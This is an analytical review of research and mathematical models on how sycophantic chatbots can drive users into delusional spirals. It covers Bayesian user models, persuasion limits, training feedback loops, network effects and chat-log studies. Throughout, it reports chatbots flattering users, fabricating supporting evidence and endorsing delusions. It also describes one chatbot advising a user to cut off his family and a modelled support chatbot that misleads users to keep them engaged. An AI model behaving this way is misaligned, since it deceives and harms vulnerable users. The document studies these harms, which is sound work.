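We can see what her knowledge is worth by supposing that she knows π exactly and that the chatbot may fabricate. A reply that contradicts her must be honest, since a sycophantic reply would have agreed, so it counts for the full 0.405. A reply that agrees with her counts for less:

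| Known sycophancy rate π | Weight of a reply that agrees | Weight of a reply that disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.405 |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0 | Never happens |

A user who weighed replies this way would move towards the truth on average at any π below 1, so she would have no tipping point. The informed user still has difficulty mostly because she has to work out π from the same replies she uses to judge the vaccines.

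Suppose that she now favours the falsehood and voices it in every message, and that the chatbot agrees 70 per cent of the time. A chatbot with π = 0.5 would agree that often if vaccines are safe, and so would one with π = 0.25 if they are dangerous. She can't tell these two cases apart while she keeps voicing the same view, however long the conversation. Voicing the opposite view would help, because the first chatbot would agree with it 80 per cent of the time and the second only 55 per cent. An informed user sometimes does this because she draws her statements at random according to her belief, but she does it less often as she grows surer.

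This helps explain why her risk peaks at intermediate values of π. In the simulations with a fabricating chatbot, her rate of spirals was significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5 and fell from 0.6 upwards. A chatbot that rarely flatters does little harm. If it nearly always flatters, it agrees with both sides of the question, so she soon recognises the flattery and disregards its agreement. She then learns little about vaccines, and her belief stays near 50 per cent. At intermediate values, she can remain unsure whether the chatbot is flattering her for long enough that a run of misleading agreement convinces her.

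The factual sycophant was more effective against informed users than the fabricating one. Its rate of spirals rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true facts leaves fewer statistical traces, and the agreement rates support this explanation. At π = 1, a fabricating chatbot agrees with the false answer every time, which an honest chatbot would almost never do over a long conversation. A factual sycophant agrees with it 64 per cent of the time, close to the 60 per cent rate at which an honest chatbot would agree with a true answer.

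A factual sycophant is a problem for the user only because she doesn't know π. If she knew that π was 1, we calculate that she would learn more per reply from it than from an impartial chatbot (about 0.10 to 0.12 log-odds on average, compared with 0.08). When it contradicted her, she could infer that both headlines went against her, because it would have used a favourable one if it had one.

Chandra and colleagues plot rates that stay below 2 per cent for informed users, whichever chatbot they talk to, but go up to 50 per cent for naive users.

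### Bayesian persuasion

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) had already shown that a persuader can influence a rational person who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. Its example is a prosecutor and a judge, who both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses what investigation to run, but must report the outcome honestly.

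If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can raise this to 60 per cent with a test that comes back positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. A positive result leaves the judge exactly 50 per cent sure that the defendant is guilty, so she convicts, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the test to produce convictions.

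*Bayesian Persuasion* also states that this kind of influence is limited, because a rational person's average belief after the evidence must equal her belief before it. Here, the judge assigns a probability of guilt of 0.5 to 60 per cent of defendants and zero to the other 40 per cent, which averages to her original 0.3. The prosecutor can't raise her average confidence, so he can only arrange for it to be just high enough to convict as often as possible.

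*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an emotional support chatbot whose objective is to keep the user talking. She continues only if she thinks she is likely enough to be in a bad emotional state. The chatbot always tells her when she is, and it can keep her trust while sometimes telling her the same thing when she is fine. For example, if 20 per cent of users are in a bad state and users keep talking when they put the probability at 50 per cent or more, then under the formula the chatbot can mislead a quarter of the users who are fine. By our calculation, that doubles the share who keep talking, from 20 to 40 per cent.

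Unlike both of these senders, the chatbot in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues doesn't prefer any particular conclusion. It is also allowed to fabricate, which the prosecutor is not, and the user has to guess its strategy. But the limit on average beliefs still applies to the informed user, provided that her assumptions about the chatbot are right, and the limit is tight.

To work out how tight this limit is, imagine many conversations in which vaccines are safe half of the time and dangerous half of the time, with chatbots whose sycophancy rates vary as she expects. We stop each conversation when she first becomes 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous. If her beliefs are calibrated, she is right at least 99 times for every time she is wrong. She can be right only in the conversations where vaccines are dangerous, and there are as many of these as there are conversations where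 vaccines are safe. So she can be wrong in at most 1 in 99 of the conversations where they are safe, or about 1 per cent.

No strategy can get around this limit if she understands the strategy, even one that involves fabrication, selection or a deliberate plan to deceive. The limit applies to her average risk over all values of π, so her risk can be above the limit at some sycophancy rates if it is below it at others. The simulated rates fit that pattern.

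The same arithmetic shows that persuasion works so much better on the judge because she convicts at 50 per cent certainty. If she convicted only when 99 per cent sure, the best possible investigation would raise convictions from 30 to about 30.3 per cent. A sycophantic chatbot might therefore influence what an informed user does on a hunch much more than what she is nearly certain of. Chandra and colleagues report results only for near certainty, so they may understate the risk to informed users in decisions that need less confidence.

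### Is the naive user an ideal Bayesian?

The title, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, has shaped how others describe the result. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the ideal Bayesian as someone who should by definition be immune to manipulation. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots encourage emotional attachment, cites the paper as showing that sycophancy can drive spirals even in an ideally rational user and that warnings are not enough of a safeguard. *CoMPASS* doesn't mention that most of the effect depends on the user being naive.

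A Bayesian user can still be manipulated. Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a belief given a model of where the evidence comes from. If the model is wrong, correct updating can lead to a false conclusion, and more evidence can increase the error. The naive user's model is wrong because she treats replies selected to match her own statement as a fair sample of the facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a Bayesian who assumes that a chatbot's examples come from the true process when they come from her own hypothesis.

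The naive user also cannot learn that she is wrong about the chatbot, because she gives sycophancy zero probability and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Under her assumptions, the chatbot should agree with her at most 60 per cent of the time, whatever the truth is, so twenty agreeing replies in a row would have a probability of at most about 1 in 27,000. A fabricating chatbot at π = 1 gives her a hundred in a row, and she still does not suspect it. Most statisticians would not call a reasoner ideal if she never checked her model against results like that.

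The naive case shows that good reasoning about evidence doesn't protect someone who has misjudged its source. This is less surprising than the title suggests, but it is useful because it means we can't infer from someone's spiral that they reason badly. Chandra and colleagues are open about the assumption and call this user naive throughout. The description may also fit many people, who have had little reason to think about how a chatbot chooses what to tell them.

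The informed user is a harder case for a critic, because her model of the chatbot is correct and her uncertainty about π is reasonable. The title's claim holds for her too, since sycophancy raises her rate of spirals above the baseline and nothing else in the simulation could have caused the increase. But a person who is rightly 99 per cent sure of her beliefs will still be wrong about some of them, and sycophancy can raise her error rate to at most about 1 per cent on average.

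Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter at scale, and they quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who pointed out that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people. That is a good reason to care about rare harms in general. But we can't multiply the simulation's rates by the number of ChatGPT users, because those rates depend on arbitrary parameters and describe 100 rounds on one evenly balanced question.

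The simulation seems more encouraging about warnings than its reputation suggests. Turning a naive user into an informed one cuts her risk from as much as 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. But a warning label might not have the same effect. The informed user knows the chatbot's strategy in detail and does a joint calculation over a hundred replies, and a banner that reads "this chatbot may be too agreeable" gives a user neither that knowledge nor the ability to do the calculation. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He recognised that the chatbot was flattering him, but he lacked the detailed knowledge of the model's informed user, and the chatbot still manipulated him.

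The paper came out on 22 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*. Two later models build on it. Gallacher's lets the chatbot's sycophancy change during the conversation. In the log-odds equation of Ghosh and colleagues, flattery has almost no effect on an informed user. This leaves out the interesting part of the original simulation, where an informed user still responds to agreement because some of it is honest, and can be misled as a result.

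### One fact and a 50 per cent start

The simulation reduces belief to a single question on which the user starts out evenly divided. Few of the claims in reported spirals would have started at even odds. For example, someone who had never considered whether they had broken modern encryption would presumably think it very unlikely.

The starting point makes an enormous difference. We repeated our calculation for a naive user and a fabricating chatbot at π = 0.5:

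| Initial belief in the truth | Chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 88% | 0.4% |
| 98.9% | About 2 in a million |

A user who starts out sceptical will mostly voice her scepticism, and the chatbot will validate it. A completely sycophantic chatbot (π = 1) therefore protects a true belief as effectively as a false one. With such a chatbot, a user who is 88 per cent sure of the truth has a risk of only 0.06 per cent, no worse than the 0.1 per cent she would face with an impartial one. Chandra and colleagues report that raising the initial belief in the truth lowers every rate without changing the pattern across conditions, but this probably holds only for modest increases.

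The model therefore has trouble with a case like that of Brooks. A chain of claims might account for it. If each new idea seemed about as likely as not once he had accepted the one before, he may never have had to jump from doubt to certainty on an outlandish claim. A single binary fact can't represent such a chain, but we don't know of any reason the model couldn't be extended to a sequence of facts.

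The model also assumes a generous supply of evidence. Every round brings two new, independent headlines about the question, which let an impartial chatbot correct the user. There would be no such headlines about a private theory about numbers. Without informative data, the threshold for π falls to zero, and the tipping point is at 50 per cent for any amount of sycophancy.

### Opinions drawn from belief

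The results also depend on the assumption that users sample their statements from their beliefs. A user therefore voices the side she thinks less likely fairly often, and the chatbot then supports that side. If she is 90 per cent sure of the falsehood, about one in ten of the sycophantic replies still supports the truth.

A more assertive user might always state whichever answer she currently thinks more likely. We calculated that this leaves the threshold at 1/6 but moves the tipping point to 50 per cent for every π above that threshold. At π = 0.5, the chance of a spiral with a fabricating chatbot rises from 31 to 38 per cent. A user who only asked neutral questions would give the chatbot nothing to validate, so there would be no feedback loop.

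Real messages don't follow either rule closely. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, people who had been through delusional spirals endorsed a delusion in only 15.3 per cent of their messages, and the chatbots did so in 28.6 per cent of theirs. The users' figure doesn't measure how sure they were, because most messages in a long conversation are probably about something else, such as a follow-up question or a request for help with a draft. If only some messages concern the claim, a 100-round conversation in the model would correspond to a much longer real one.

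The simulated sycophant also responds only to the user's latest statement. A chatbot that kept supporting her usual view when she wavered, as ChatGPT did with Brooks, would be more dangerous.

### An upper bound on human robustness?

The Decoder reports that the researchers see the model as an upper bound on how robust people can be. If even an ideal reasoner can spiral, real people should do worse.

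The argument doesn't hold in general, because some departures from Bayesian reasoning make people less vulnerable. Suppose the naive user gives each reply only half the weight that her own assumptions call for. She reasons worse, but we calculate that her chance of a spiral at π = 0.5 falls from 31 to 25 per cent, because it takes a longer run of bad luck to move her past the tipping point. Someone who ignores chatbots completely can't spiral with one. Stubbornness, forgetfulness and boredom also protect people from a source they wrongly trust.

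The naive user's results therefore roughly estimate what happens to someone who trusts a chatbot completely and takes in everything it says. They are not an upper bound on robustness, because a real person could easily be more robust by being a little suspicious.

The informed user better deserves the title, since nobody could make better use of the same replies. But even her limit applies only to someone who relies solely on the chatbot. Anyone who can look up the study or ask a doctor about the flu shot can get evidence that the chatbot did not select.

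## Slower and wider loops: adapting chatbots, retraining and other people

The models so far keep the chatbot's sycophancy fixed and include only the user and the chatbot. But developers retrain chatbots partly on what users like, and users discuss their new beliefs with other people. Both create wider feedback loops, which usually take much longer to complete than an exchange of messages.

### Sycophancy that changes with approval

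Paul Gallacher's 2026 preprint *When Sycophancy Becomes Endogenous* extends the simulation by Chandra and colleagues so that the user's satisfaction changes how sycophantic the chatbot is. In a one-sentence summary without equations, Ghosh and colleagues report that this two-way coupling speeds up spirals and that sycophancy can emerge from the coupling itself.

A small example of our own suggests what else such a coupling might do. We took the single-user log-odds equation with r = 0.5, where a leaning grows only if the gain a exceeds 1. We then assumed that surer users reward agreement more and that the chatbot adapts quickly, so that the gain rises from 0.9 with an undecided user to 3 with a certain one:

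a = 0.9 + 2.1·(2p − 1)²

A user who starts below 63 per cent drifts back to neutral, but one who starts above it climbs to 92 per cent. A developer who tested this chatbot only on undecided users would think it safe. The chatbot would also be harder to fix later, because a convinced user stays convinced until the developer lowers the 0.9 to about 0.55.

Researchers disagree about how strongly approval pushes real chatbots towards agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. The episode shows that sycophancy can change a lot between versions, but it doesn't show that approval caused the change.

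*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the problem is built into preference training. A rater who has to pick the better of two replies can't express everything she values, but her choice can still convey a feature as simple as agreement. On this view, collecting more preferences won't help.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found more mixed evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to score how agreeable the replies were in three datasets of human preferences. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters in Chatbot Arena still favored the more agreeable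 reply by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment favored the less agreeable one by 2.3. The results therefore seem to depend a good deal on whom researchers ask and how, which counts against the view that no preference data could help.

Developers also use language models as judges when training chatbots. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows a possible mechanism but is weak evidence of its usual size.

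A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without any retraining. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points when a profile of the user came directly before the question. An earlier conversation, even one with a different user, also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. A chatbot with a memory might therefore become more agreeable over weeks of use. However, the test messages were written in advance, so the experiment did not measure how users respond to the models.

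### Models that learn from people who learn from models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu, He, Chugh and Kleiman-Weiner, describes a feedback loop through training. A language model learns beliefs from its users' data and repeats them to all its users, and a later version learns from the result. Lock-in is a state in which some beliefs are dominant and persistent and the alternatives have nearly disappeared.

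In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one language model estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps taking noisy measurements and, at every step, combines them with the language model's latest report. The language model combines the reports of all the users. It gives each user's report a weight λ₁, which represents the strength of preference learning, and each user gives the language model's report a weight λ₂. At a weight of 1, the recipient accepts the other side's stated certainty in full, and at a lower weight, the recipient discounts it. Both sides treat what they hear as independent evidence, which is called persuasion bias.

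The group locks in if

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the loop gain from the users to the language model and back. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues concede that people tend to trust a source less when it represents a larger group, so a large N doesn't guarantee lock-in.

Below the threshold, everyone's estimate approaches the truth, though not always with the right degree of certainty. We calculate that a single user with a loop gain of 0.9 eventually counts each of her measurements as if it were ten. Above the threshold, old evidence gains weight faster than new evidence arrives. At a gain of 1.1, measurements from the first ten trips end up with about 61 per cent of the total weight, however many more the users take. (The theorem as printed refers to each user's private estimate, which always approaches the truth. It must mean the combined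 one.)

"False" here covers any belief that isn't exactly right. If only the users take measurements, we calculate that 100 users at a gain of 1.1 would typically lock in an estimate that is off by less than 2 per cent of the typical error in a single measurement. They would be far too certain of it, but an estimate that accurate is hardly a delusion. The result is more worrying if early users share a mistake, because shared errors don't cancel out and later corrections would carry too little weight to remove them.

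To simulate this with opinions in ordinary language, the researchers had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people and the authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's beliefs and announced a summary, and the people then revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust it. The four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, came from posts on a Reddit debating forum. On each topic, the group ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some simulated people moved to more hedged positions, so agreement with the authority didn't always make them more extreme. Nobody received outside evidence, whereas the mathematical model supplies it at every step.

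The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, which contains about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and ChatGPT models. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if training completes the feedback loop between users and models, variety should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. On their main measure, the decline sped up at all three version changes they could test.

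Other results are less clear. Over the whole period, variety on these topics fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers followed individual heavy users and controlled for other factors, all six measures of variety showed declines, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers aren't certain why the drops happen. A new version may be better at some tasks and attract different questions. People can also write about fewer topics without becoming surer of anything, so the data are weak evidence about conviction.

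### When an interest runs away

Recommender systems had a similar loop before chatbots did. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item changes whenever the system shows it, and a system that uses her clicks to decide what to show next. Her interest is weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching new extremes, even if it sometimes returns to where it started, and strongly degenerate if it moves away from there without limit and stays away.

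The simplest version is

interest(next) = (1 + k)·interest + b

If k is positive, interest grows exponentially unless it starts at the balance point. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. The doubling model of echoes uses the same equation, with the echo credit w in place of k and b = 0. In the news aggregator model of Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, k is −0.3, so the reader's opinion doesn't degenerate however one-sided the news is.

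With random variation, strong degeneracy follows if no single step exceeds some limit and the average outward push stays above a fixed minimum once interest is far enough from the middle. We checked these conditions for the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model. She meets them when the sycophancy rate is above the threshold of 1/6, because each reply moves her by a fixed amount and the push doesn't weaken as she nears certainty.

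Weak degeneracy requires only some chance of a rise when interest is high and some chance of a fall when it is low. These conditions are so mild that knowing they are met is not very informative. Even an interest that fades on average can meet them, although it might take longer than a lifetime to become extreme.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the user's psychology determines whether an interest degenerates, while the recommender affects only the speed, unless it stops showing the item. They simulated a system that chose five items out of 100 at each step. Recommenders that learned from clicks soon narrowed the user's interests to about five items, while random recommendations changed her interests much more slowly. Adding a little randomness to a perfectly accurate recommender sped up degeneration, because the recommender discovered items that could hook the user faster. Adding more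 randomness slowed degeneration.

Their best remedy was continual exploration with a steady supply of new items, so that the system doesn't have to show any item indefinitely. This is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the user can bring up the same theory every day. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) also criticises the assumption that items are independent, since recommenders work by finding connections between them. The same criticism applies to beliefs, since someone who accepts that a new theory breaks encryption will probably find it easier to believe that security agencies are watching her.

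### Other people in the loop

Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, adds a friend to the simulation of Chandra and colleagues. After talking to the chatbot, the user talks to the friend, who assumes the user is an ordinary honest informant. With a fully sycophantic chatbot and a naive user, the friend's belief shifts by about 10 per cent over ten rounds. Informed users almost never become deluded, but they pass on 85 to 95 per cent as much distortion as naive users. A chatbot that reports only true facts reduces the effect by about 85 per cent.

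Konigsberg suggests that an informed user's moderate views don't put her friend on guard. That may happen in life, but the friend in the model is never on guard. A likelier explanation is that the simulation compares the friend's belief with what it would have been if the chatbot had been impartial, so missing information counts as distortion. We calculated the friend's average belief after ten reports, starting from 50 per cent:

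| What the user believes | Friend's average confidence in the truth |
|---|---|
| She is sure of the truth | 65% |
| She is undecided | 50% |
| Half of such users are sure of the truth, half of the falsehood | 50% |

With a fully sycophantic chatbot, informed users stay near the second row and naive users are close to the third. The friend loses the same amount of truth on average in both cases, but only some naive users pass on a delusion. The result is a good argument that warnings don't restore lost information, but a weaker one that cautious users spread false beliefs.

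Ghosh and colleagues also model a whole community. Each ordinary person follows the single-user equation, which includes the chatbot, and also moves towards the beliefs of her contacts. A few well-connected people, the "teachers", start with the same false belief as everyone else but move towards the truth at a constant speed v, unaffected by what anyone says.

The community's average log-odds m, positive on the delusional side, changes at the rate

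dm/dt = h(m) + K·(T − m)

Here h(m) is the change without teachers, and T is the teachers' log-odds. K, the teachers' pull, is the strength of conformity multiplied by the average number of contacts and by ω, the share of connections that lead to a teacher. Ordinary people's influence on one another cancels out of the average because friends who share a delusion don't correct it.

Well-connected teachers have disproportionate reach. If everyone has about the same number of contacts, teachers who make up 1 per cent of the community have about 1 per cent of the connections. In a network with large hubs, their share under the formula can be 10 per cent.

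The tipping time is the moment when the delusional state stops existing and the average belief has to slide towards the truth. If the two switching rates are equal and there is no other outside evidence, the formula reduces to

tipping time = (barrier/K + T₀)/v

where T₀ is the teachers' starting position and the barrier is the evidence needed to reverse a belief when the chatbot's gain is a − K. We worked through a case with r = 0.5 and a = 2, in which people without teachers settle at 90 per cent belief in the delusion. With a pull of 0.5, the community tips once the teachers are 66 per cent sure of the truth. With a pull of 0.2 they need to be 96 per cent sure, and with 0.1, more than 99.9 per cent.

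Suppose that a campaign has a fixed budget equal to reach times speed, ω·v. Ghosh and colleagues claim that a few fast teachers at large hubs then beat many slow ones. Their derivation contains a condition that their conclusion leaves out: the teachers must start out more deluded than the average belief at which the community tips. In our example, that belief is between 72 and 78 per cent, and the two strategies in this table cost the same:

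| Teachers' initial belief in the delusion | Tipping time, few fast teachers (K = 0.1, v = 1) | Tipping time, many slow teachers (K = 0.5, v = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| 62% | 8.2 | 5.8 |

Speed matters more than reach when the teachers first have to give up a strong delusion of their own, but reach matters more when they are already fairly sceptical. A campaign that recruits doctors or science teachers should therefore probably try to recruit many of them.

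The advice also assumes that teachers can become surer without limit and that their influence grows in proportion. Taken literally, it favours a teacher who has almost no contacts and becomes almost infinitely certain almost at once. If we cap the teachers' confidence at 99 per cent in our example, any group with a pull below about 0.15 fails to tip the community at any speed. The budget is also an assumption, and there is no obvious reason why doubling the number of people reached should use as much of it as doubling how fast they change their minds.

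Simulations matched the predicted tipping time well on several kinds of large network. The match was poor when conformity was weak and on networks where a person's contacts tend to know one another, as in many families and groups of friends. The settings listed for the first set of plots don't meet the formula's requirement that a − K be at least 2√(r₁r₂), which is 1.13 at those settings, because a is only 1. By our calculation, such a community has a single resting state at about 77 per cent belief in the delusion, and would return there if the teachers gave up.

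The network never changes in this model, but a spiral can cut the user off from people who might have interrupted it. Konigsberg recounts that the accountant Eugene Torres cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. In the equation, cutting those ties would lower K and leave the chatbot's push unchanged.

### Minutes, weeks and training cycles

The same loop gain has very different consequences at different speeds. At a gain of 1.1, a push grows tenfold in about 25 trips. We chose plausible trip lengths to see what this means:

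| Loop | One trip | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| User and chatbot exchange messages | 2 minutes | 50 minutes |
| User and friend talk once a week | 1 week | 6 months |
| Users and successive models learn from each other | 6 months | 12 years |

The slower loops can have quick effects because they change the conditions under which the fast loop runs. One round of training can change the gain in millions of conversations at once, and a user who loses a friend has one less source of correction during every later exchange with the chatbot.

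The evidence for these loops is uneven. Chat logs record the message-by-message loop most directly because they contain what both sides wrote. There is evidence that some raters favour agreement and that training and user profiles can make chatbots agree more, but these parts of the approval loop were studied separately, with different people and models. The WildChat results may be a trace of the full training loop. The effects of friends and teachers described in this section come entirely from simulations, although the damage to real relationships is well documented.

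Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments to separate the loop from everything else that changes when a new model comes out. AI companies are best placed to run them, but outside researchers could build a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users but not others. That would test the chatbot's effect on people within weeks. Testing whether the next model learns from those people would require access to its training.

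## Estimating the loop from real conversations

The equations so far mostly use invented parameters. To estimate real ones, researchers need long records of conversations between a user and a chatbot, with the messages in order. Mehta and colleagues had such records for 19 people who had been through delusional spirals, and they estimated how well each speaker's messages predict the messages that follow. They found that users and chatbots influenced each other, but the largest influence was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later messages.

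### Nineteen people and 390,000 messages

Jared Moore, who also worked on the Mehta paper, and his colleagues describe the logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The researchers collected the logs between September 2025 and January 2026 through an online survey and the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some of the participants. About half of the logs contain a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half contain discussions of whether the chatbot is sentient. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o.

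The logs contain many replies of the kind the echo models assume. The chatbot restated what the user had said in 36 per cent of its messages, and ascribed grand significance to her or her ideas in 37.5 per cent. The restatements are echoes, while the claims of grand significance look more like the inflated replies that can strengthen a belief even under simple averaging.

Everyone in the sample reported psychological harm, and the researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusion, so the sample has no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots as heavily and stayed well. It can show how a spiral unfolds, but not how often spirals happen or how these users differ from heavy users who stayed well.

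The number of messages also makes the sample look bigger than it is. By our count, one person accounts for 31 per cent of all messages and two people for 48 per cent. Five people who each contributed a single conversation together account for less than 1 per cent.

### Two different counts of delusional messages

Moore and colleagues report that more than 45 per cent of all messages show signs of delusion. Mehta and colleagues, using almost the same logs, report signs of delusion in 15.3 per cent of user messages and 28.6 per cent of chatbot messages, which we calculate is 22.4 per cent of all messages.

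The two papers count different things. The 45 per cent covers a category of eight codes, four for each speaker. A chatbot message counts if it endorses a delusion, implies that the chatbot has feelings, exaggerates the chatbot's abilities, or dwells on themes such as awakening and emergence. A user message counts if the user treats the chatbot as a person with rights. Mehta and colleagues use only the code for endorsing a delusion, which requires apparent belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. The earlier paper's figure for users on that code is 15.5 per cent, so the two papers agree on this point.

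Another difference is that the 45 per cent figure weights each of the 19 people equally, whereas the lower figures pool all the messages, so heavy users count for more.

The narrower measure is better for estimating a feedback loop because a user can write about consciousness and awakening without believing anything false. The broad category also includes the code for exaggerated abilities, on which the labelling model and the human raters agreed little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement).

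### Four pathways of influence

Mehta and colleagues separate four ways in which an earlier message can affect a later one:

- **Chatbot to user**, which they call belief reinforcement.
- **User to chatbot**, or belief mirroring.
- **User to herself**, or belief entrenchment. People tend to stick to a belief once they have stated it.
- **Chatbot to itself**, or self-consistency maintenance.

Each speaker has an equation for the log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion:

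user's log-odds = α_U + β_CU·z_CU + β_UU·z_UU

chatbot's log-odds = α_C + β_UC·z_UC + β_CC·z_CC

The letters after each β and z give the direction, so CU means from chatbot to user. The intercept α is the speaker's baseline, which applies when no earlier delusional message still has any influence. Each z is a running total of the influence along one pathway, and β converts it into log-odds. Before each new message from the speaker on the receiving end, the total changes according to

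z(next) = e^(−λ)·(z + u)

Here u is 1 if the source's latest message endorsed a delusion and 0 if it didn't. If the source sent several messages in the meantime, u is the number that did. The decay rate λ determines how much of the total remains after each turn.

For example, the chatbot's influence on itself has an average β of 1.24 and a λ of 0.27, so 76 per cent of the influence remains after each turn. The chatbot's baseline log-odds of writing a delusional message are −2.56, a probability of about 7 per cent. By our calculation, one delusional message raises the log-odds that its next message will be delusional by 0.95, which takes the probability to 17 per cent. The increase is 0.72 for the message after that and 0.55 for the following one.

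The baselines and β values differ from person to person, but everyone shares the same four decay rates. Two people wrote or received nearly half the messages, so the estimates of how long influence lasts probably fit those two people better than the other seventeen.

All four totals reset to zero when a new conversation starts. This is a reasonable simplification for a chatbot without memory, but users can themselves carry the influence from one conversation to another. One participant had the chatbot write a description of its own personality and then pasted it into many later conversations.

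### Does the chatbot's influence improve the prediction?

In the one-directional alternative, the chatbot does not influence the user. Her delusional messages depend only on her baseline and her earlier messages, while the chatbot can still mirror her and build on its own earlier replies. This model represents the idea that the chatbot only goes along with a delusion that the user produces herself.

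Mehta and colleagues fitted both models to the logs and compared them with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more probable the observed labels are under the larger model. The test statistic, χ², was about 3,000 with three degrees of freedom, one each for the average strength of the pathway missing from the smaller model, its variation between people and its decay rate. Any value above 7.8 would be significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance is very unlikely to explain the larger model's better fit.

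Adding the chatbot's influence improves prediction only slightly. The log-likelihood rises by about 1,500 over 181,000 user messages. We calculate that this raises the probability the model assigns to the correct label by an average of 0.8 per cent per user message. With this much data, even a small improvement can be highly statistically significant.

The test also covers only half of the loop. A feedback loop needs the user to influence the chatbot too, and Mehta and colleagues did not test a model without that influence. Their evidence for it is the estimated coefficient, which averages 2.57 with a 95 per cent interval from −3.16 to 8.31. They describe all four pathways as significant, but this interval includes zero. It would be surprising if users had no influence on chatbots, so the more likely explanation is that 19 people are too few to estimate the average precisely when the coefficient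 varies so much between them.

### What prediction can show about cause

The comparison relies on Granger causality. One series of events Granger-causes a second if the past of both series predicts the second's future better than the second's past alone. A series can pass this test without being a cause, and Mehta and colleagues say that their estimates are not definitive evidence of causal influence.

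A shared topic is one way this could happen. Suppose a user has as many conversations about her theory as about cooking. She and the chatbot each endorse a delusion in 60 per cent of their messages about the theory and 2 per cent of their messages about cooking, and no message influences any other. By our calculation, her next message still endorses a delusion 58 per cent of the time if the chatbot's last one did, and 19 per cent of the time if it didn't.

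The model also accounts for her own earlier messages, but the few yes-or-no labels it uses for them capture the topic imperfectly. The chatbot's messages would then improve the prediction without having any effect on her. The same problem could inflate the estimated self-influence of both speakers. Adding a baseline for each conversation would remove some of this bias, but the model has baselines only for people.

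The user's state of mind can also change during the weeks that a log covers. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose manic episode was brought on by substance use, and whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. In a case like this, the drug could make the user's messages more delusional for days, and the chatbot's replies would shift with them, but the log would not record the drug use.

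A subtler problem is that the chatbot's reply depends on the user's whole message, while the statistical model uses only the message's label. Suppose the user asks, "What should I do first, now that they know about me?" A labeller might reasonably decide that this doesn't endorse a delusion. The chatbot responds to the implication with a plan for evading surveillance, which does count as endorsing one. If the user then says outright that she is under surveillance, the chatbot's reply will have predicted it. But she may already have held the belief when she asked the question, and the reply may only have been a better measure of that belief than the label on her message.

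The influence could still be real. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT shows how a reply can introduce ideas the user didn't have, and we would expect a large χ² if replies like that matter. But the size of χ² doesn't measure how much of the dependence is causal, because more data of the same kind would raise it further even if all of the dependence came from shared topics.

### The accuracy of the labels

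A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the messages, because there were far too many for people to read. Mehta and colleagues compared a sample of its labels with the majority judgement of three human raters:

| | Precision | Recall | Agreement between human raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| User messages | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Precision is the share of messages the language model labelled delusional that most human raters also considered delusional, and recall is the share of messages most raters considered delusional that the model found. By this standard, a third of the user messages the model labelled delusional were false alarms. The human raters also often disagreed with each other, so part of the difficulty is deciding what a single message expresses.

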